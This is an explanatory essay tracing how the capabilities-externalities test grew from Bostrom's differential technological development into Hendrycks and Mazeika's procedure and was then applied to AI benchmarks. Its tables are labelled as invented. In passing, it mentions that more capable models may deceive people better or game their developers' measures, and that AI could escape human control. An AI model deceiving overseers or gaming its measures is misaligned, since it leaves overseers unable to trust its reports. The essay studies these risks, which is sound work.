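# How the capabilities-externalities test was extended from AI safety methods to benchmarks

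## What a benchmark does, and why its side effects matter

AI safety researchers try to make AI systems less likely to cause harm, whether through accidents, misuse or a loss of human control. Some of their work also makes the systems more capable in general, including at reasoning, planning and ordinary tasks. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, named this side effect a capabilities externality and asked their colleagues to check for it. They had mainly training methods in mind. Others later asked whether benchmarks, the standardised tests the field uses to compare models, have the same side effect. This is harder to answer for benchmarks than for training methods, because a benchmark affects models only through the people who try to score well on it.

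### Dataset, benchmark and leaderboard

MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits from 1998. Burges, Cortes and LeCun made it from older images from a US standards agency, according to the textbook chapter *Datasets* in *Fairness and Machine Learning*. The usual version has 70,000 small pictures, each labeled with the correct digit, with 60,000 for training a model and 10,000 for testing it. These labeled pictures are the dataset, which becomes a benchmark once people add a task (naming the digit) and a scoring rule (the share of test pictures that the model gets right). The leaderboard is the public ranking of the results, which LeCun kept on a personal website for several years. In February 1999, the simplest method on it got 12% of the test pictures wrong and the best, a neural network, got 0.7% wrong. Current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025, *The Benchmarking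 Epistemology*), and the field regards MNIST as solved.

People often use one name for a dataset and for a benchmark that draws on it. ImageNet is a database of labelled photographs that had grown to about 32,000 categories by 2011. The yearly ImageNet competition used only 1,000 of them, and practitioners usually mean the competition's data when they say "ImageNet". The difference matters for side effects because a team can train on a dataset without entering the competition.

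A benchmark score is an average over the test items. Freiesleben and Zezulka explain when that average is a fair estimate of how a model would do on new items of the same kind. The test items must be independent of the model, which rules out training on them. There must also be enough of them, drawn independently from a single source. Broader claims, such as that a model with a high MNIST score can read handwriting, need further evidence.

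Benchmarks for today's language models follow the same scheme with more elaborate scoring. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI published in August 2024, contains 500 problems from open-source software projects. For each problem, the model receives a description of a fault and the code from before the repair. It then edits the code, and passes only if the edited code passes tests that the model has not seen.

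The makers of a capability benchmark present it as a measure of what a model can do. Examples are SWE-bench Verified and MMLU, a set of 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions. The makers of a safety benchmark present it as a measure of a safety property, such as honesty or resistance to malicious use. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined many safety benchmarks, including a test of sycophancy, a language model's tendency to repeat back whatever answer the user prefers.

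Safety benchmarks and capabilities benchmarks both consist of items, a scoring rule and usually a ranking. They differ only in what their makers claim the score measures, and that claim can be wrong. For example, researchers have used MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversation questions graded by a language model, to measure alignment, meaning how well a model does what people want of it. But people also want a capable assistant, so a high score may reflect little more than the model's general capabilities.

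### How a benchmark speeds up research

"For better or worse, benchmarks shape a field," the computer architect David Patterson wrote about processors in 2012. Ren and colleagues quote the line at the start of their paper. Engineers can use good benchmarks to settle their arguments and build on the better design, but if a benchmark is bad, a manufacturer can tune a chip to run the test program quickly while real programs stay slow.

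AI researchers adopted benchmarks because they had trouble showing any progress. In 1966 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert assigned a group of students to build a large part of a visual system in one summer. After two decades of similarly ambitious promises, DARPA, the US defence agency that funded much of the work, had no good way to tell whether anyone was getting closer to fulfilling them. In the late 1980s it began publishing data for narrow, concrete tasks and grading the results on data the contestants had not seen. This made progress measurable, so funders could again justify paying for the research.

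Benchmarking also made feedback quick. *Datasets* quotes the computational linguist Kenneth Ward Church as saying that researchers in DARPA's speech-recognition programme at first objected to two tests a year but were soon testing themselves every hour.

Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) gives a gloomier account of the same programme. According to the article, DARPA's first speech benchmark, in 1987, showed that the most advanced AI systems could not beat simple statistical methods, and this result helped cause a long funding shortage. The two accounts are compatible because a benchmark can shift effort between approaches as well as add to it. In this case, one approach to AI lost standing and money while the statistical approach, the ancestor of today's machine learning, gained.

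Competition increases the effort people put into a benchmark. In October 2006 the film-rental company Netflix offered $1 million for better predictions of its customers' ratings, and over nearly three years 5,169 teams sent in 44,014 entries. Researchers had proposed the most successful technique, matrix factorisation, for film recommendations by 1998. The leaderboard provided public proof that it beat the alternatives, and that was enough to change what people used.

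Finally, a benchmark can supply training material. Practitioners have long trained image models on ImageNet before adapting them to other tasks. The connection is closer with language models because of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training strengthens whatever scored well. An automatically graded benchmark already provides both the tasks and the grader. For an article for the research group Epoch AI, Chris Barber and JS Denain interviewed 18 people at AI labs and at start-ups that sell such sets of tasks and graders, known as environments. They report that the same environment can be used for training or benchmarking, and that some environments derive directly from prominent benchmarks. An employee of one start-up estimated that demand for training is 10 to 20 times demand for benchmarking. This is only one seller's estimate,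 but it is plausible that demand for training is greater.

Benchmark tasks nearly always have answers that a computer can check, so a lab can train on very similar tasks without touching the test items. In *2025 LLM Year in Review* (December 2025), OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy said that teams inevitably do this, and that their models become strong on just those kinds of tasks. "Training on the test set is a new art form," he wrote. The slang for this is "benchmaxxing", which Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) applies to developers who prioritize high scores even while their models lag in the underlying skills.

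For older image benchmarks, the evidence that rising scores reflect real ability is fairly reassuring. Recht and colleagues rebuilt the ImageNet test set using the original procedure, and every model did worse on the new one, by about as much as the field had gained in five years. But the models kept nearly the same order, so the higher-scoring ones were in fact better. In his book *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt doubts that this stability carries over to language models, because nobody outside the labs knows what data those models were trained on.

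Two recent coding benchmarks show that scores can be an unreliable measure of capability. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that every leading model the company tested could reproduce the original bug fix, or exact details of the problem text, for some tasks. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, and the pass rate of leading models on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the company then estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were faulty, and withdrew its recommendation.

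A benchmark's side effects depend on whether the skills developers build to score well on it carry over to other work. If they do, whoever published the benchmark has helped speed up AI in general, and if they don't, the benchmark wastes developers' effort and advances AI little. Some carry-over seems likely, since scores on unrelated benchmarks tend to rise together, but Epoch AI leaves open whether this is because one underlying ability is growing or because companies are working on every domain at once.

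No one can say how AI would have developed without benchmarks. Hardt calls competition on leaderboards the main way machine learning advances, but says in the same essay that researchers observed their success in hindsight and never explained it. Still, the influence of benchmarks may be growing. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, argues that raising a score is expensive but well understood, and that making a meaningful benchmark is much less well understood. University of Cambridge's *Who evaluates the evaluator* (2026) extends this point to AI agents that improve themselves. Such an agent keeps only the changes that raise its score, so the test sets both the direction and the limit of the improvement. If methods exist for raising almost any score, AI's development depends a good deal on which scores people choose to publish.

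### The externality and the test

In economics, an externality is a harm or benefit to people who had no part in the activity that caused it. For example, a factory's smoke dirties the neighbours' washing, and a beekeeper's bees pollinate the orchard next door. Neither the factory owner nor the beekeeper considers these effects when deciding how much to produce, so there is more smoke and there are fewer bees than would be best for society as a whole.

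Hendrycks and Mazeika applied the word "externality" to research. They use "general capabilities" to mean things like a model's accuracy on typical tasks, its decisions in typical environments and its reasoning on typical problems. The externality arises when a researcher sets out to raise a safety metric, a score that stands for some safety property, and general capabilities rise too. The researcher reports the safety gain but may never measure the gain in capabilities. Unlike with factory smoke, people disagree about whether this externality is harmful or beneficial.

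Under the test, a safety project should improve safety more than general progress would have anyway. If the next, more capable model would have brought the same gain by itself, the project has not moved safety ahead of capability.

One argument for such a test is that faster growth in capabilities raises the risk from AI. Stronger systems amplify existing dangers, such as weapons development and disinformation, and people may lose control of systems that exceed human intelligence. *Safety and General Capabilities*, a section of an AI safety textbook, adds that a model that reasons better may also deceive people better, and that a stronger optimiser may find more ways to game the measures its developers set. On this view, a safety project that speeds up AI can leave less time to prepare for these dangers.

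Others expect more capable models to be safer. Such models make fewer random mistakes and are better at avoiding harmful answers. A model that understands the world better is less likely to cause unintended damage, and one that plans further ahead may take more care over steps it cannot undo. Hendrycks and Mazeika give several of these examples themselves, and they add that a strong AI could help people make wiser decisions. People who find this persuasive welcome a gain in capabilities as a by-product.

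Hendrycks and Mazeika leave the dispute unsettled. They call the effect of capabilities on safety mixed, and conclude that a researcher who wants to be sure of helping should look for gains that do not depend on that effect. This reasoning holds even for someone mildly optimistic about capable models, because when a safety score rises with every new model, it is hard to tell what safety researchers have added. It is weaker against a thorough optimist. They also advise more cautious researchers to avoid raising general capabilities at all, and anyone who thinks that most safety will come from better models can object that this means giving up useful work.

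For benchmarks, the test splits into two questions. The first is whether a better score means more safety than general progress would have brought, and the second is whether publishing the benchmark leads people to do work that raises general capabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika also recommend benchmarks to safety researchers because they make a goal concrete and draw a large community to it, but the same properties make a badly chosen benchmark harmful.

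The main steps in the test's history are these:

- 2002: The philosopher Nick Bostrom publishes a paper on existential risks, those that could destroy humanity or permanently curtail its potential. It contains the principle of differential technological development: speed up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones.
- 2021: Hendrycks and three co-authors publish *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a research agenda.
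- 2022: Hendrycks and Mazeika define capabilities externalities and publish the X-Risk Sheet, a questionnaire on which authors assess how a paper affects existential risk from AI. Researchers begin to judge datasets and environments in the same terms.
- 2022 to 2025: Organisers of prize competitions set rules for new safety benchmarks.
- 2023: Safety organisations start to build tests of raw capability.
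- 2024: Ren and colleagues measure how closely scores on safety benchmarks follow general capabilities.
- 2026: Epoch AI describes a full set of benchmarks for AI's ability to do AI research as a possible early warning of runaway growth in capabilities.

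## 2002 to 2020: Differential technological development

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom thought it misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25%, and he expected most of the danger to come from advanced technology. His recommendations included differential technological development.

### Bostrom's principle

Bostrom wrote that if a technology is feasible and promises large profits, it is probably impossible to stop everyone from developing it. Many powers act independently, surveillance is limited, and some technologies need neither rare materials nor large factories. An imperfect ban is sometimes good enough, as with the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. But Bostrom also had in mind nanobots, microscopic machines that might copy themselves in the wild until they had destroyed the biosphere, so that a single breach of a ban could be fatal.

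People can still influence how fast each technology develops, and possibly which comes first. Bostrom therefore proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. For nanotechnology, this means deploying defences before many independent powers can attack. For biotechnology, it means promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

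Some developments help attackers and defenders equally. Bostrom counted these as neutral for security, except when they come from countries "we identify as responsible". The later test for AI research is similar, because a project that raises safety and general capabilities equally does not change the balance between them.

In 2002 Bostrom wanted superintelligence, an AI much smarter than the best human minds, to arrive sooner. He accepted that it would be dangerous, but he thought people would have to face that danger eventually and that having superintelligence early would help them deal with the other risks. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, finds this argument remarkable and suspects that few people would now consider work on superintelligence protective. He wonders whether such opinions simply depend on which technology people fear most at the time,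 which in 2002 was more often nanotechnology than AI.

Bostrom qualified the conclusion in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He still saw a case for hurrying, because a superintelligence could protect people from the dangers of nanotechnology, whereas if nanotechnology came first they would have to survive both dangers in turn. But this argument assumes that creating a superintelligence is equally risky at any time. Bostrom expected the risk to fall over several decades, partly because researchers had only recently recognised the problem of controlling such a system and needed time to solve it.

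He also distinguished dangers that build up over time from dangers that come with a single transition. The longer humanity goes without technologies that could prevent an asteroid strike, the more likely one becomes, which is a reason to develop them quickly. Creating a superintelligence may be more like crossing a minefield, where preparation matters more than speed because running twice as fast does not halve the risk.

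The principle alone does not settle whether to slow AI down. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (Betz, 2017), a map of the book's arguments, includes an argument against slowing it down. On this argument, society will not take the prospect of superintelligence seriously, and so will not prepare seriously for it, until a large research effort is under way. An effort that starts early has less existing technology to build on and so takes longer to succeed, which leaves more time to prepare. The argument depends on how societies respond to warnings, which Bostrom's principle does not help predict.

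The philosopher Toby Ord endorsed a milder version in *The Precipice* (2020), a book on existential risk. He wrote that preventing a risky technology may be too difficult, but that speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones may reduce the risk. A researcher can act on this without stopping anyone else's work.

### Why the order matters

Suppose that in 2020 people expect a dangerous technology to arrive in 2040 and the defence against it in 2048. The unprotected period is the gap between the two dates, here eight years, or zero if the defence comes first. If each unprotected year carries a 2% chance of disaster, the chance of getting through all eight is 0.98⁸, or about 85%, so the chance of disaster is about 15%. The table shows how different interventions change this risk. All the numbers are invented.

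| What changes | Hazard arrives | Defence arrives | Unprotected years | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2040 | 2048 | 8 | 14.9% |
| Both arrive ten years sooner | 2030 | 2038 | 8 | 14.9% |
| Both develop twice as fast from 2020 | 2030 | 2034 | 4 | 7.8% |
| Defence arrives five years sooner | 2040 | 2043 | 3 | 5.9% |
| Defence arrives five years sooner, hazard five years later | 2045 | 2043 | 0 | 0% |

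Moving both dates by the same amount achieves nothing. Developing both technologies twice as fast halves the unprotected period. Bostrom gave a similar reason in 2002 for wanting superintelligence early: it would speed up nanotechnology and so shorten the time between dangerous nanobots and adequate defences. But the 7.8% in the table holds only if would-be attackers work no faster than before. If they also work twice as fast, each year carries two years' worth of danger and the chance of disaster returns to 14.9%. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom noted that speeding up everything would only change the units for measuring time. Nielsen adds that a superintelligence makes matters worse if it helps attackers more than defenders.

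The unprotected period ends only when people use the defence. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg gives the example of the electronic locks that the United States began fitting to its nuclear weapons in the 1960s to prevent unauthorised use. The military resented the locks, was slow to install them, and may have deliberately set the codes to a row of zeros. Sandberg's example of a defence that could arrive in time is encryption that can withstand quantum computers. Fully developed quantum computers would break nearly all the encryption in use when he wrote, but people foresaw this, so they could start on a replacement before such machines existed.

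A long-run argument also supports caring more about the order in which technologies are developed than about the speed. The forum summary *Differential technological development* quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who argues that economic and technological progress must eventually level off. Faster progress makes life better in the meantime, but people in the distant future reach the same plateau either way. If the world of 1800 had magically become the world of 1900, the next century would have been much more pleasant, and afterwards the same things would have happened a hundred years sooner. But a catastrophe that ends human history would leave no later generations to reach the plateau.

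### From technologies to research

The principle was mainly advice for people who fund and regulate technology. An individual researcher seldom decides whether a technology gets built. Bostrom and others also define technology narrowly, which excludes much of what might reduce the risk from AI, such as philosophical insights and changes in political institutions.

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon proposed a broader version, differential intellectual progress, in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012). They argued that a society should advance its wisdom, philosophical sophistication and understanding of risks faster than its technological power. For AI researchers, this means they should choose problems so that work on making AI safe stays ahead of work on making it powerful.

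Brian Tomasik expanded on the idea in the Foundational Research Institute's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project*. He thought people with different aims could all gain from it, but cautioned that a change can leave everyone with more resources without giving everyone more of what they value.

In a 2014 passage that Nielsen quotes, the computer scientist Stuart Russell called regulation of basic research infeasible and misdirected. He wanted AI researchers instead to change their field's goal to building intelligence that is provably aligned with human values. He argued that they should treat this alignment as an intrinsic part of AI, much as fusion researchers treat containment as part of their field.

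Safety researchers still had to decide what to do about projects that would make AI both safer and more capable. The forum post *Considerations for trading off capabilities and safety impacts of AI research* discussed this during the debate over GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI at first held back in 2019 for fear of misuse. According to the post, there was some consensus that people working on AI safety need not worry much about advancing capabilities, and that newcomers might even do capabilities research to help their careers. The best argument for this was that if one researcher doesn't do the work, someone else probably will within about six months.

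The post's author mostly agreed. Worry about capabilities had led the author to pass up some ambitious projects, and each time someone else did the work soon afterwards. But nobody seemed to have studied the question systematically, and researchers who want to continue their work have an obvious motive to believe it does no harm. The post therefore proposed that one to four people study the question, for up to two years if it proved tractable. They would write guidelines to help researchers judge when to worry about a project's effect on capabilities, and whether the worry is serious enough to drop the project or change how they publish it.

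The table above helps in assessing the six-month argument. A paper that brings the hazard half a year closer adds half a year to the unprotected period, unless it also brings the defence closer. If each new result builds on the last, a series of such papers could bring the hazard forward by several years, even though half a year may seem acceptable for one useful safety result. Every researcher involved could still say that the work was about to happen anyway.

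Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, looked for principles to direct technical AI research towards reducing existential risk. Critch drew on that work in a post, *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, where he assessed established research areas by how much he thought contributing to them, or learning from them, might help. These assessments could help a researcher choose a field, but they were one person's judgement and applied to whole areas, which can contain both helpful and harmful papers.

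### Objections and replies

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, restated the principle for governments, companies and research funders. Their model is climate policy, where governments have deliberately promoted low-emission technologies. They recommend advancing technologies that make a risky technology safer, defend against it or replace it. Sandberg, a co-author, gives solar power as an example of this approach working well. Public money supported solar power while it was too expensive to compete. The price of a solar module falls by about 20% each time the total number shipped doubles, so ten doublings cut it by almost 90%.

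In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that steering research can make a difference even if every important technology arrives eventually, because it still matters when a technology arrives, who builds it and in what circumstances. He was answering the objection, common among scientists, that steering research is futile because someone will build any technology that is feasible. He pointed out that scientists almost never raise this objection when a government offers them more money. Nor do they ask for cuts on the ground that foreign researchers will do the same work anyway.

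The objection is harder to answer when countries are rivals. Suppose a technology brings its inventors a small benefit but does everyone a larger harm. If each country expects another to build it, each may decide that it might as well build it and take the benefit. Bostrom imagined the inventors of a device that will destroy the world consoling themselves with the thought, "Fortunately, we got the grant to build it!"

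Restraint also becomes harder as the number of groups involved grows. Suppose 20 laboratories independently consider a dangerous experiment, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 64%, and with 100 laboratories it is over 99%. Sandberg replies that the same arithmetic favours protective work, because a good defensive project can go ahead even if most funders wrongly reject it, as long as one of them pays for it. This is a good reason to put more effort into speeding up defences than into slowing down hazards, but it does not help when a hazard is close and the defence is far off.

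Sandberg reviewed past bans on technologies and found none that was completely effective. Bans worked best when few people wanted the technology, as with human cloning, or when it needed large and visible facilities, as with nuclear weapons. They worked badly when the technology was cheap, portable and popular. In the 1990s the US government tried to limit the spread of strong encryption through export controls and largely failed, because code is easy to copy. AI falls somewhere in between, because the largest models need conspicuous data centres but a training method in a published paper spreads as easily as encryption did.

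Nielsen thinks Bostrom was too dismissive of bans. He writes that the locks on a house won't stop a determined burglar but are still worth having. Sandberg also found that bans affect research and commercial use more than they affect the technology itself, because researchers mostly work in the open and want funding and prestige. So rules and norms may influence what academics publish even where they cannot stop a technology altogether.

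Another objection is that nobody can predict which technologies will be dangerous. Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, said it would make war impossible. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked out how to design surfaces that do not reflect radar. Military censors saw no reason to keep the work secret, and American engineers later used it to build a stealth bomber.

Sandberg replies that prediction is sometimes feasible, especially when the danger follows from the technology's basic nature. Before anyone had built a nuclear weapon, physicists knew it would be far more destructive than a conventional one, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones. Prediction is also easier when a technology improves gradually or spreads slowly. Sandberg is less hopeful about general-purpose technologies, whose effects are unpredictable and often mixed.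 This is a serious limitation for AI, because a method that makes a model better at reasoning is much harder to assess than a protective tool with one direct use.

Sandbrink and colleagues seem to have become more cautious about how much differential technology development can do. In the October 2022 version of *Differential technology development*, they present the idea as a principle of responsible innovation and say it may still be useful late in the spread of a harmful technology. In the December 2023 revision, they call it a "consideration" and "one lens", to combine with broader governance. They still hold that people can sometimes foresee a technology's effects and change its timing.

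The most damaging objection, in my view of the literature's own examples, is that many technologies both protect and threaten.

Nielsen gives the example of the missile shield that Ronald Reagan proposed for the United States. Many analysts argued that this seemingly defensive technology would make a first strike more likely, because the country that had it would be safe from retaliation. Even vaccines can help an attacker protect his own side from a disease he plans to release. Bostrom listed surveillance among the technologies that reduce risk, but Nielsen expects it to increase risk by default. When Nielsen asked well-informed people about brain-computer implants, some told him they were obviously defensive and others said they were obviously offensive.

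Sandberg answers that people who disagree about whether a technology is good or bad often agree about what would make it safer. This works for seat belts, which do little except protect people, but less well when the protection depends on the hazard. Some defences can only be built after the thing they defend against, and AI companies often argue that they need more capable systems to make progress on alignment. Nielsen and many others argue that some alignment and safety work has plausibly sped up the arrival of superintelligence. If both claims are true, the label "safety research" is very weak evidence of a project's overall effect.

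Some critics distrust the people who would steer technological development. According to a commenter, the forum essay *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* argues that the effects of technologies are hard to predict, that dangerous ones such as AI can also protect people, and that those who steer have motives besides improving the world. The commenter finds these arguments too weak to justify developing technology as fast as possible, and that seems right. They are reasons to steer cautiously and to seek independent assessments, as Nielsen recommends.

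Nielsen notes that leaving safety to the market works well when customers bear the risk and can see it. After three Comets, the first commercial jet airliners, crashed within a year, other manufacturers quickly learned to build safer planes. Markets do much worse when harm is slow, is hard to measure or falls on third parties. All three are true of the harm a research paper might do by speeding up dangerous AI.

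### The missing measurement

By 2020 a safety researcher who accepted the principle still had no way to check whether a particular paper met it. The principle concerns the order in which technologies arrive, and a single paper may bring both a dangerous system and the means of controlling it slightly closer. Nobody can observe either effect directly.

A usable check would need to replace the two shifts with measures of how much safer and how much more capable a paper's method makes a model. It would also need a baseline, because models were improving every year without help from safety researchers. The forum proposal had included a request for such guidelines, but Critch's assessments were too broad to provide them. Hendrycks and Mazeika published a procedure for individual papers in 2022.

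## 2021 and 2022: Research agendas turn the principle into a test for methods

The list of safety problems in the 2022 paper comes largely from *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a September 2021 agenda by Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues. The agenda has no test for whether safety work also makes AI more capable in general; the 2022 paper added one nine months later.

### The 2021 agenda

Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to tell machine-learning researchers which safety problems they could start on immediately, and sorted these problems into four groups. Robustness means withstanding rare events and deliberate attacks. Monitoring means noticing hazards, including abilities that a model's designers did not expect. Alignment means building models that pursue human values, including values that are hard to specify. External safety covers dangers in a model's surroundings, such as cyberattacks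 and rash decisions by political leaders.

Hendrycks and colleagues then gave each problem one to three dots for importance, neglectedness and tractability. Importance is how much risk substantial progress would remove. Neglectedness is how little attention a problem gets, so a topic among the ten most popular at leading conferences earns one dot. Tractability is how much progress researchers can expect. Anomaly detection, or spotting inputs or events that are new to a model, got three dots for importance, two for neglectedness and three for tractability. They called the ratings a rough sketch and warned that if everyone followed them, the neglected problems would suddenly become overcrowded.

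A project can do well on all three factors and still speed up AI in general. The tractability scale could even encourage this, because one dot can mean that useful work on a problem probably needs far more advanced models, and someone who cares about the problem might decide to help build those models first.

The agenda comes closest to the later test in its advice on cybersecurity. Hendrycks and colleagues expected that AI might soon help attackers more than defenders, so they asked researchers to focus on clearly defensive techniques. This advice applies Bostrom's principle to one field. But they were worried about criminals misusing a particular tool, and did not extend that worry to safety research that makes models better at everything.

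### New limits on moral philosophy and forecasting

Value clarification, which has a single dot for tractability, means using AI to do moral philosophy. People's values have changed in recent decades as they faced new questions, such as how to distribute vaccines fairly, so a powerful AI that pursues today's values might be pursuing mistaken ones. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore wanted systems that could "reason about values and philosophize at an expert level". Researchers could start by building a system that does well in the philosophy olympiad, as others were already trying to do for the mathematics olympiad. They could also train models on a stream of historical philosophy papers to predict each paper's influence on the literature. Eventually the systems would work out robust positions through debate.

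These skills are useful far beyond ethics. A model that can find the flaw in a philosophical argument can probably find flaws in other arguments, and a lab could choose its next experiment using a model that predicts which papers will matter.

In June 2022 Hendrycks and Mazeika recommended the same direction, but said researchers should use existing capabilities and "avoid advancing general research, truth-finding, or contemplation capabilities". They still hoped that the systems would one day write seminal philosophy papers. That seems to require general research ability, so the restriction makes sense only if someone else develops that ability first and safety researchers then adapt it to ethics.

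The advice on forecasting changed in a similar way. The 2021 agenda recommended systems that estimate the chances of political, epidemiological and industrial events over the next few months or years. Political leaders and military commanders could use the estimates in a crisis, when misunderstandings are most dangerous. Researchers could test a system by giving it only the data from before a pivotal historical event and asking it to predict what happened. The agenda cautions only that users might rely on the forecasts too much or take more risks because of them.

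Hendrycks and Mazeika instead called the whole area tentative. They wrote that it would be a less fruitful way to improve safety if its capabilities externalities turned out to be hard to avoid. This caution seems right, since nobody had measured the area's side effects. Forecasting requires gathering scattered information and weighing it well, and a model that learns to do this for geopolitics may well do it for other subjects.

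These concerns did not lower the ratings. Between the two papers, value clarification rose from two dots to three for importance, and forecasting rose from two to three for neglectedness. The papers used side effects on capabilities to limit how people should work on a problem, but not to rank it.

### Why the side effect matters more in a large field

Hendrycks and a colleague explained the reasoning behind the limits in Pragmatic AI Safety, a research programme they also set out in 2022. They thought safety research had not kept up with machine learning. Ten years earlier, researchers had trained AlexNet, a landmark image-recognition network, on two graphics processors, and by 2022 the leading models needed thousands. Much of the older safety research was mathematical and concerned hypothetical future systems.

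As a remedy, Hendrycks and his colleague proposed bringing in ordinary machine-learning researchers and letting them work as they usually do. These researchers break a distant goal into small problems, measure progress on each, and compete to publish under anonymous peer review. Hendrycks and his colleague thought this approach had the best record of solving technical problems in AI. They also wanted researchers to pay attention to incentives, organisations and safety culture.

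Hendrycks and his colleague based the rule on capabilities on the size of the field they hoped to create. A few dozen safety researchers who slightly improve general capabilities may do little harm, but thousands might do a lot. Competition adds to the problem, because if the easiest way to raise a safety score is to build a better model overall, many teams will do that, and their work will be hard to distinguish from capabilities research. Hendrycks and his colleague therefore proposed leaving general capabilities to other AI researchers. They believed safety researchers would give up little by doing so, since more than a dozen lines of safety research could still go ahead.

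They did allow exceptions. If safety research ever became impossible without more capable models, there would be more reason to accept the side effect. But they objected to spending years on general capabilities to start on a safety problem later.

Even a pure safety gain could bring dangerous AI closer, because companies are more likely to deploy a system that people consider safe. This complicates the rule, but Hendrycks and his colleague thought the effect was very small compared with that of working on capabilities directly. They added that anyone who took it seriously would also have to stop discussing the dangers of AI, because that discussion attracts investment.

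### The definition and the two measurements

Hendrycks and Mazeika turned this reasoning into a procedure. They began by distinguishing intelligence from good character. Someone can be knowledgeable, quick-witted and rigorous without being honest or kind, and the same may be true of a model. To make a model safer, a researcher therefore needs to improve something besides its intelligence, and needs a way to tell whether that has happened.

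They illustrate the problem with three models on a chart of general capabilities and a safety metric. Model A is the starting point. Model B has a better safety score than A and the same general capabilities. Model C also has a better safety score than A, but its general capabilities are higher too. This rise in general capabilities is the capabilities externality. B and C might seem equally good from their safety scores alone, but C's overall effect on safety is less clear.

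Hendrycks and Mazeika use "general" to refer only to typical tasks. The no-free-lunch theorem shows that no learning method beats the others on average across every task that can be defined mathematically, but most of those tasks are meaningless.

Their examples show how easily work on a safety goal can become capabilities research. One common safety goal is to make models act on human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a language model's answers, and training strengthens the kind they prefer. They usually compare answers to tasks such as summarising a text or writing code, and they prefer answers from a smarter model. Translation, search and advertising companies had long collected this kind of feedback to improve their products. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggested modelling more lasting values instead, such as knowledge and friendship, which contain less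 information about how to do ordinary tasks well.

Truthfulness is another example. A model can become more truthful by being right more often, by stating its confidence more accurately (calibration), or by reporting what it holds to be true (honesty). Only the first is plainly a general capability, so researchers who want to be sure of improving safety should work on calibration and honesty. This advice is useful because it keeps most of the original goal. A paper with "truthfulness" in its title could therefore be about safety, capabilities, or both.

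Capabilities research can also improve safety. Pretraining, in which a model learns from a large general dataset before it learns a particular task, makes models more accurate and improves several measures of robustness and monitoring. Researchers developed it mainly to advance capabilities, so the safety gains were largely accidental.

For any new method, Hendrycks and Mazeika ask for two measurements:

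1. How much does the method improve its safety metric, such as a score for detecting anomalies or for resisting attacks?
2. How much can the method raise general capabilities, as judged by something that tends to rise with them, such as accuracy on ImageNet or reward in Atari video games?

Researchers can then judge the results by either of two standards. The weaker one requires the method to improve the balance between safety and capabilities, which allows some gain in capabilities. The stricter one, meant for more cautious researchers, requires the method to leave general capabilities roughly unchanged. Model B meets both. For effects that are harder to measure, Hendrycks and Mazeika offered the X-Risk Sheet.

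Their second measurement is harder than it looks because it concerns whether people *can use* a method to raise capabilities. Testing one finished model shows only whether that model improved, and another team might gain far more by combining the method with something else.

### Anomaly detection on ImageNet

Hendrycks and Mazeika demonstrated the procedure on image classifiers. A classifier trained to recognize a thousand kinds of object will sometimes be given a picture of something else. A good anomaly detector flags that picture instead of letting the classifier label it as one of the thousand. Detectors are usually scored by the chance that they rate a randomly chosen anomaly as more anomalous than a randomly chosen ordinary picture. This chance is 50% for a useless detector and 100% for a perfect one.

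They plotted this score against ImageNet accuracy for a range of models. More accurate classifiers were generally better at detecting anomalies, even though nobody had designed them for it. This trend gives safety researchers a baseline they had lacked. One method, which they label a capabilities method, raised both numbers in line with the trend, so it made the model no safer than ordinary progress would have. But the plot also shows that researchers can improve anomaly detection without changing accuracy much.

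This is less surprising because many of the detection methods extract a better warning signal from a classifier that is already trained. They don't change the classifier, so its accuracy cannot rise.

In the version of the plot that accompanied Pragmatic AI Safety, the trend line reaches a detection score of only about 88% at perfect accuracy. If the trend holds, a classifier that never mislabels an ordinary picture would still fail to rank an anomaly above an ordinary picture in about one comparison out of eight. General progress alone would not solve the problem, which would leave work for safety researchers. But the line extends beyond the existing models, and later models might fall above or below it.

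### How much a method adds

Hendrycks and Mazeika give no formula for improving the balance. The following one is an illustration that does not come from their paper, and its numbers are invented. Suppose that researchers test five ordinary classifiers:

| Accuracy (%) | 60 | 65 | 70 | 75 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection score (%) | 71.5 | 75 | 76 | 77 | 80.5 |

The best-fitting straight line through these points has a slope of 0.4, so each extra point of accuracy usually brings 0.4 points of anomaly detection. (At 100% accuracy the line reaches 88%, like the real one.) The amount that a method adds beyond the usual rise is:

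excess = change in safety metric − slope × change in capability

Model A has an accuracy of 70% and a detection score of 76%. Four teams modify it, with these results:

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Detection score (%) | Change in detection | Usual change for that accuracy | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 70 | 82 | +6 | 0 | +6 |
| C | 80 | 80 | +4 | +4 | 0 |
| D | 75 | 84 | +8 | +2 | +6 |
| E | 65 | 76 | 0 | −2 | +2 |

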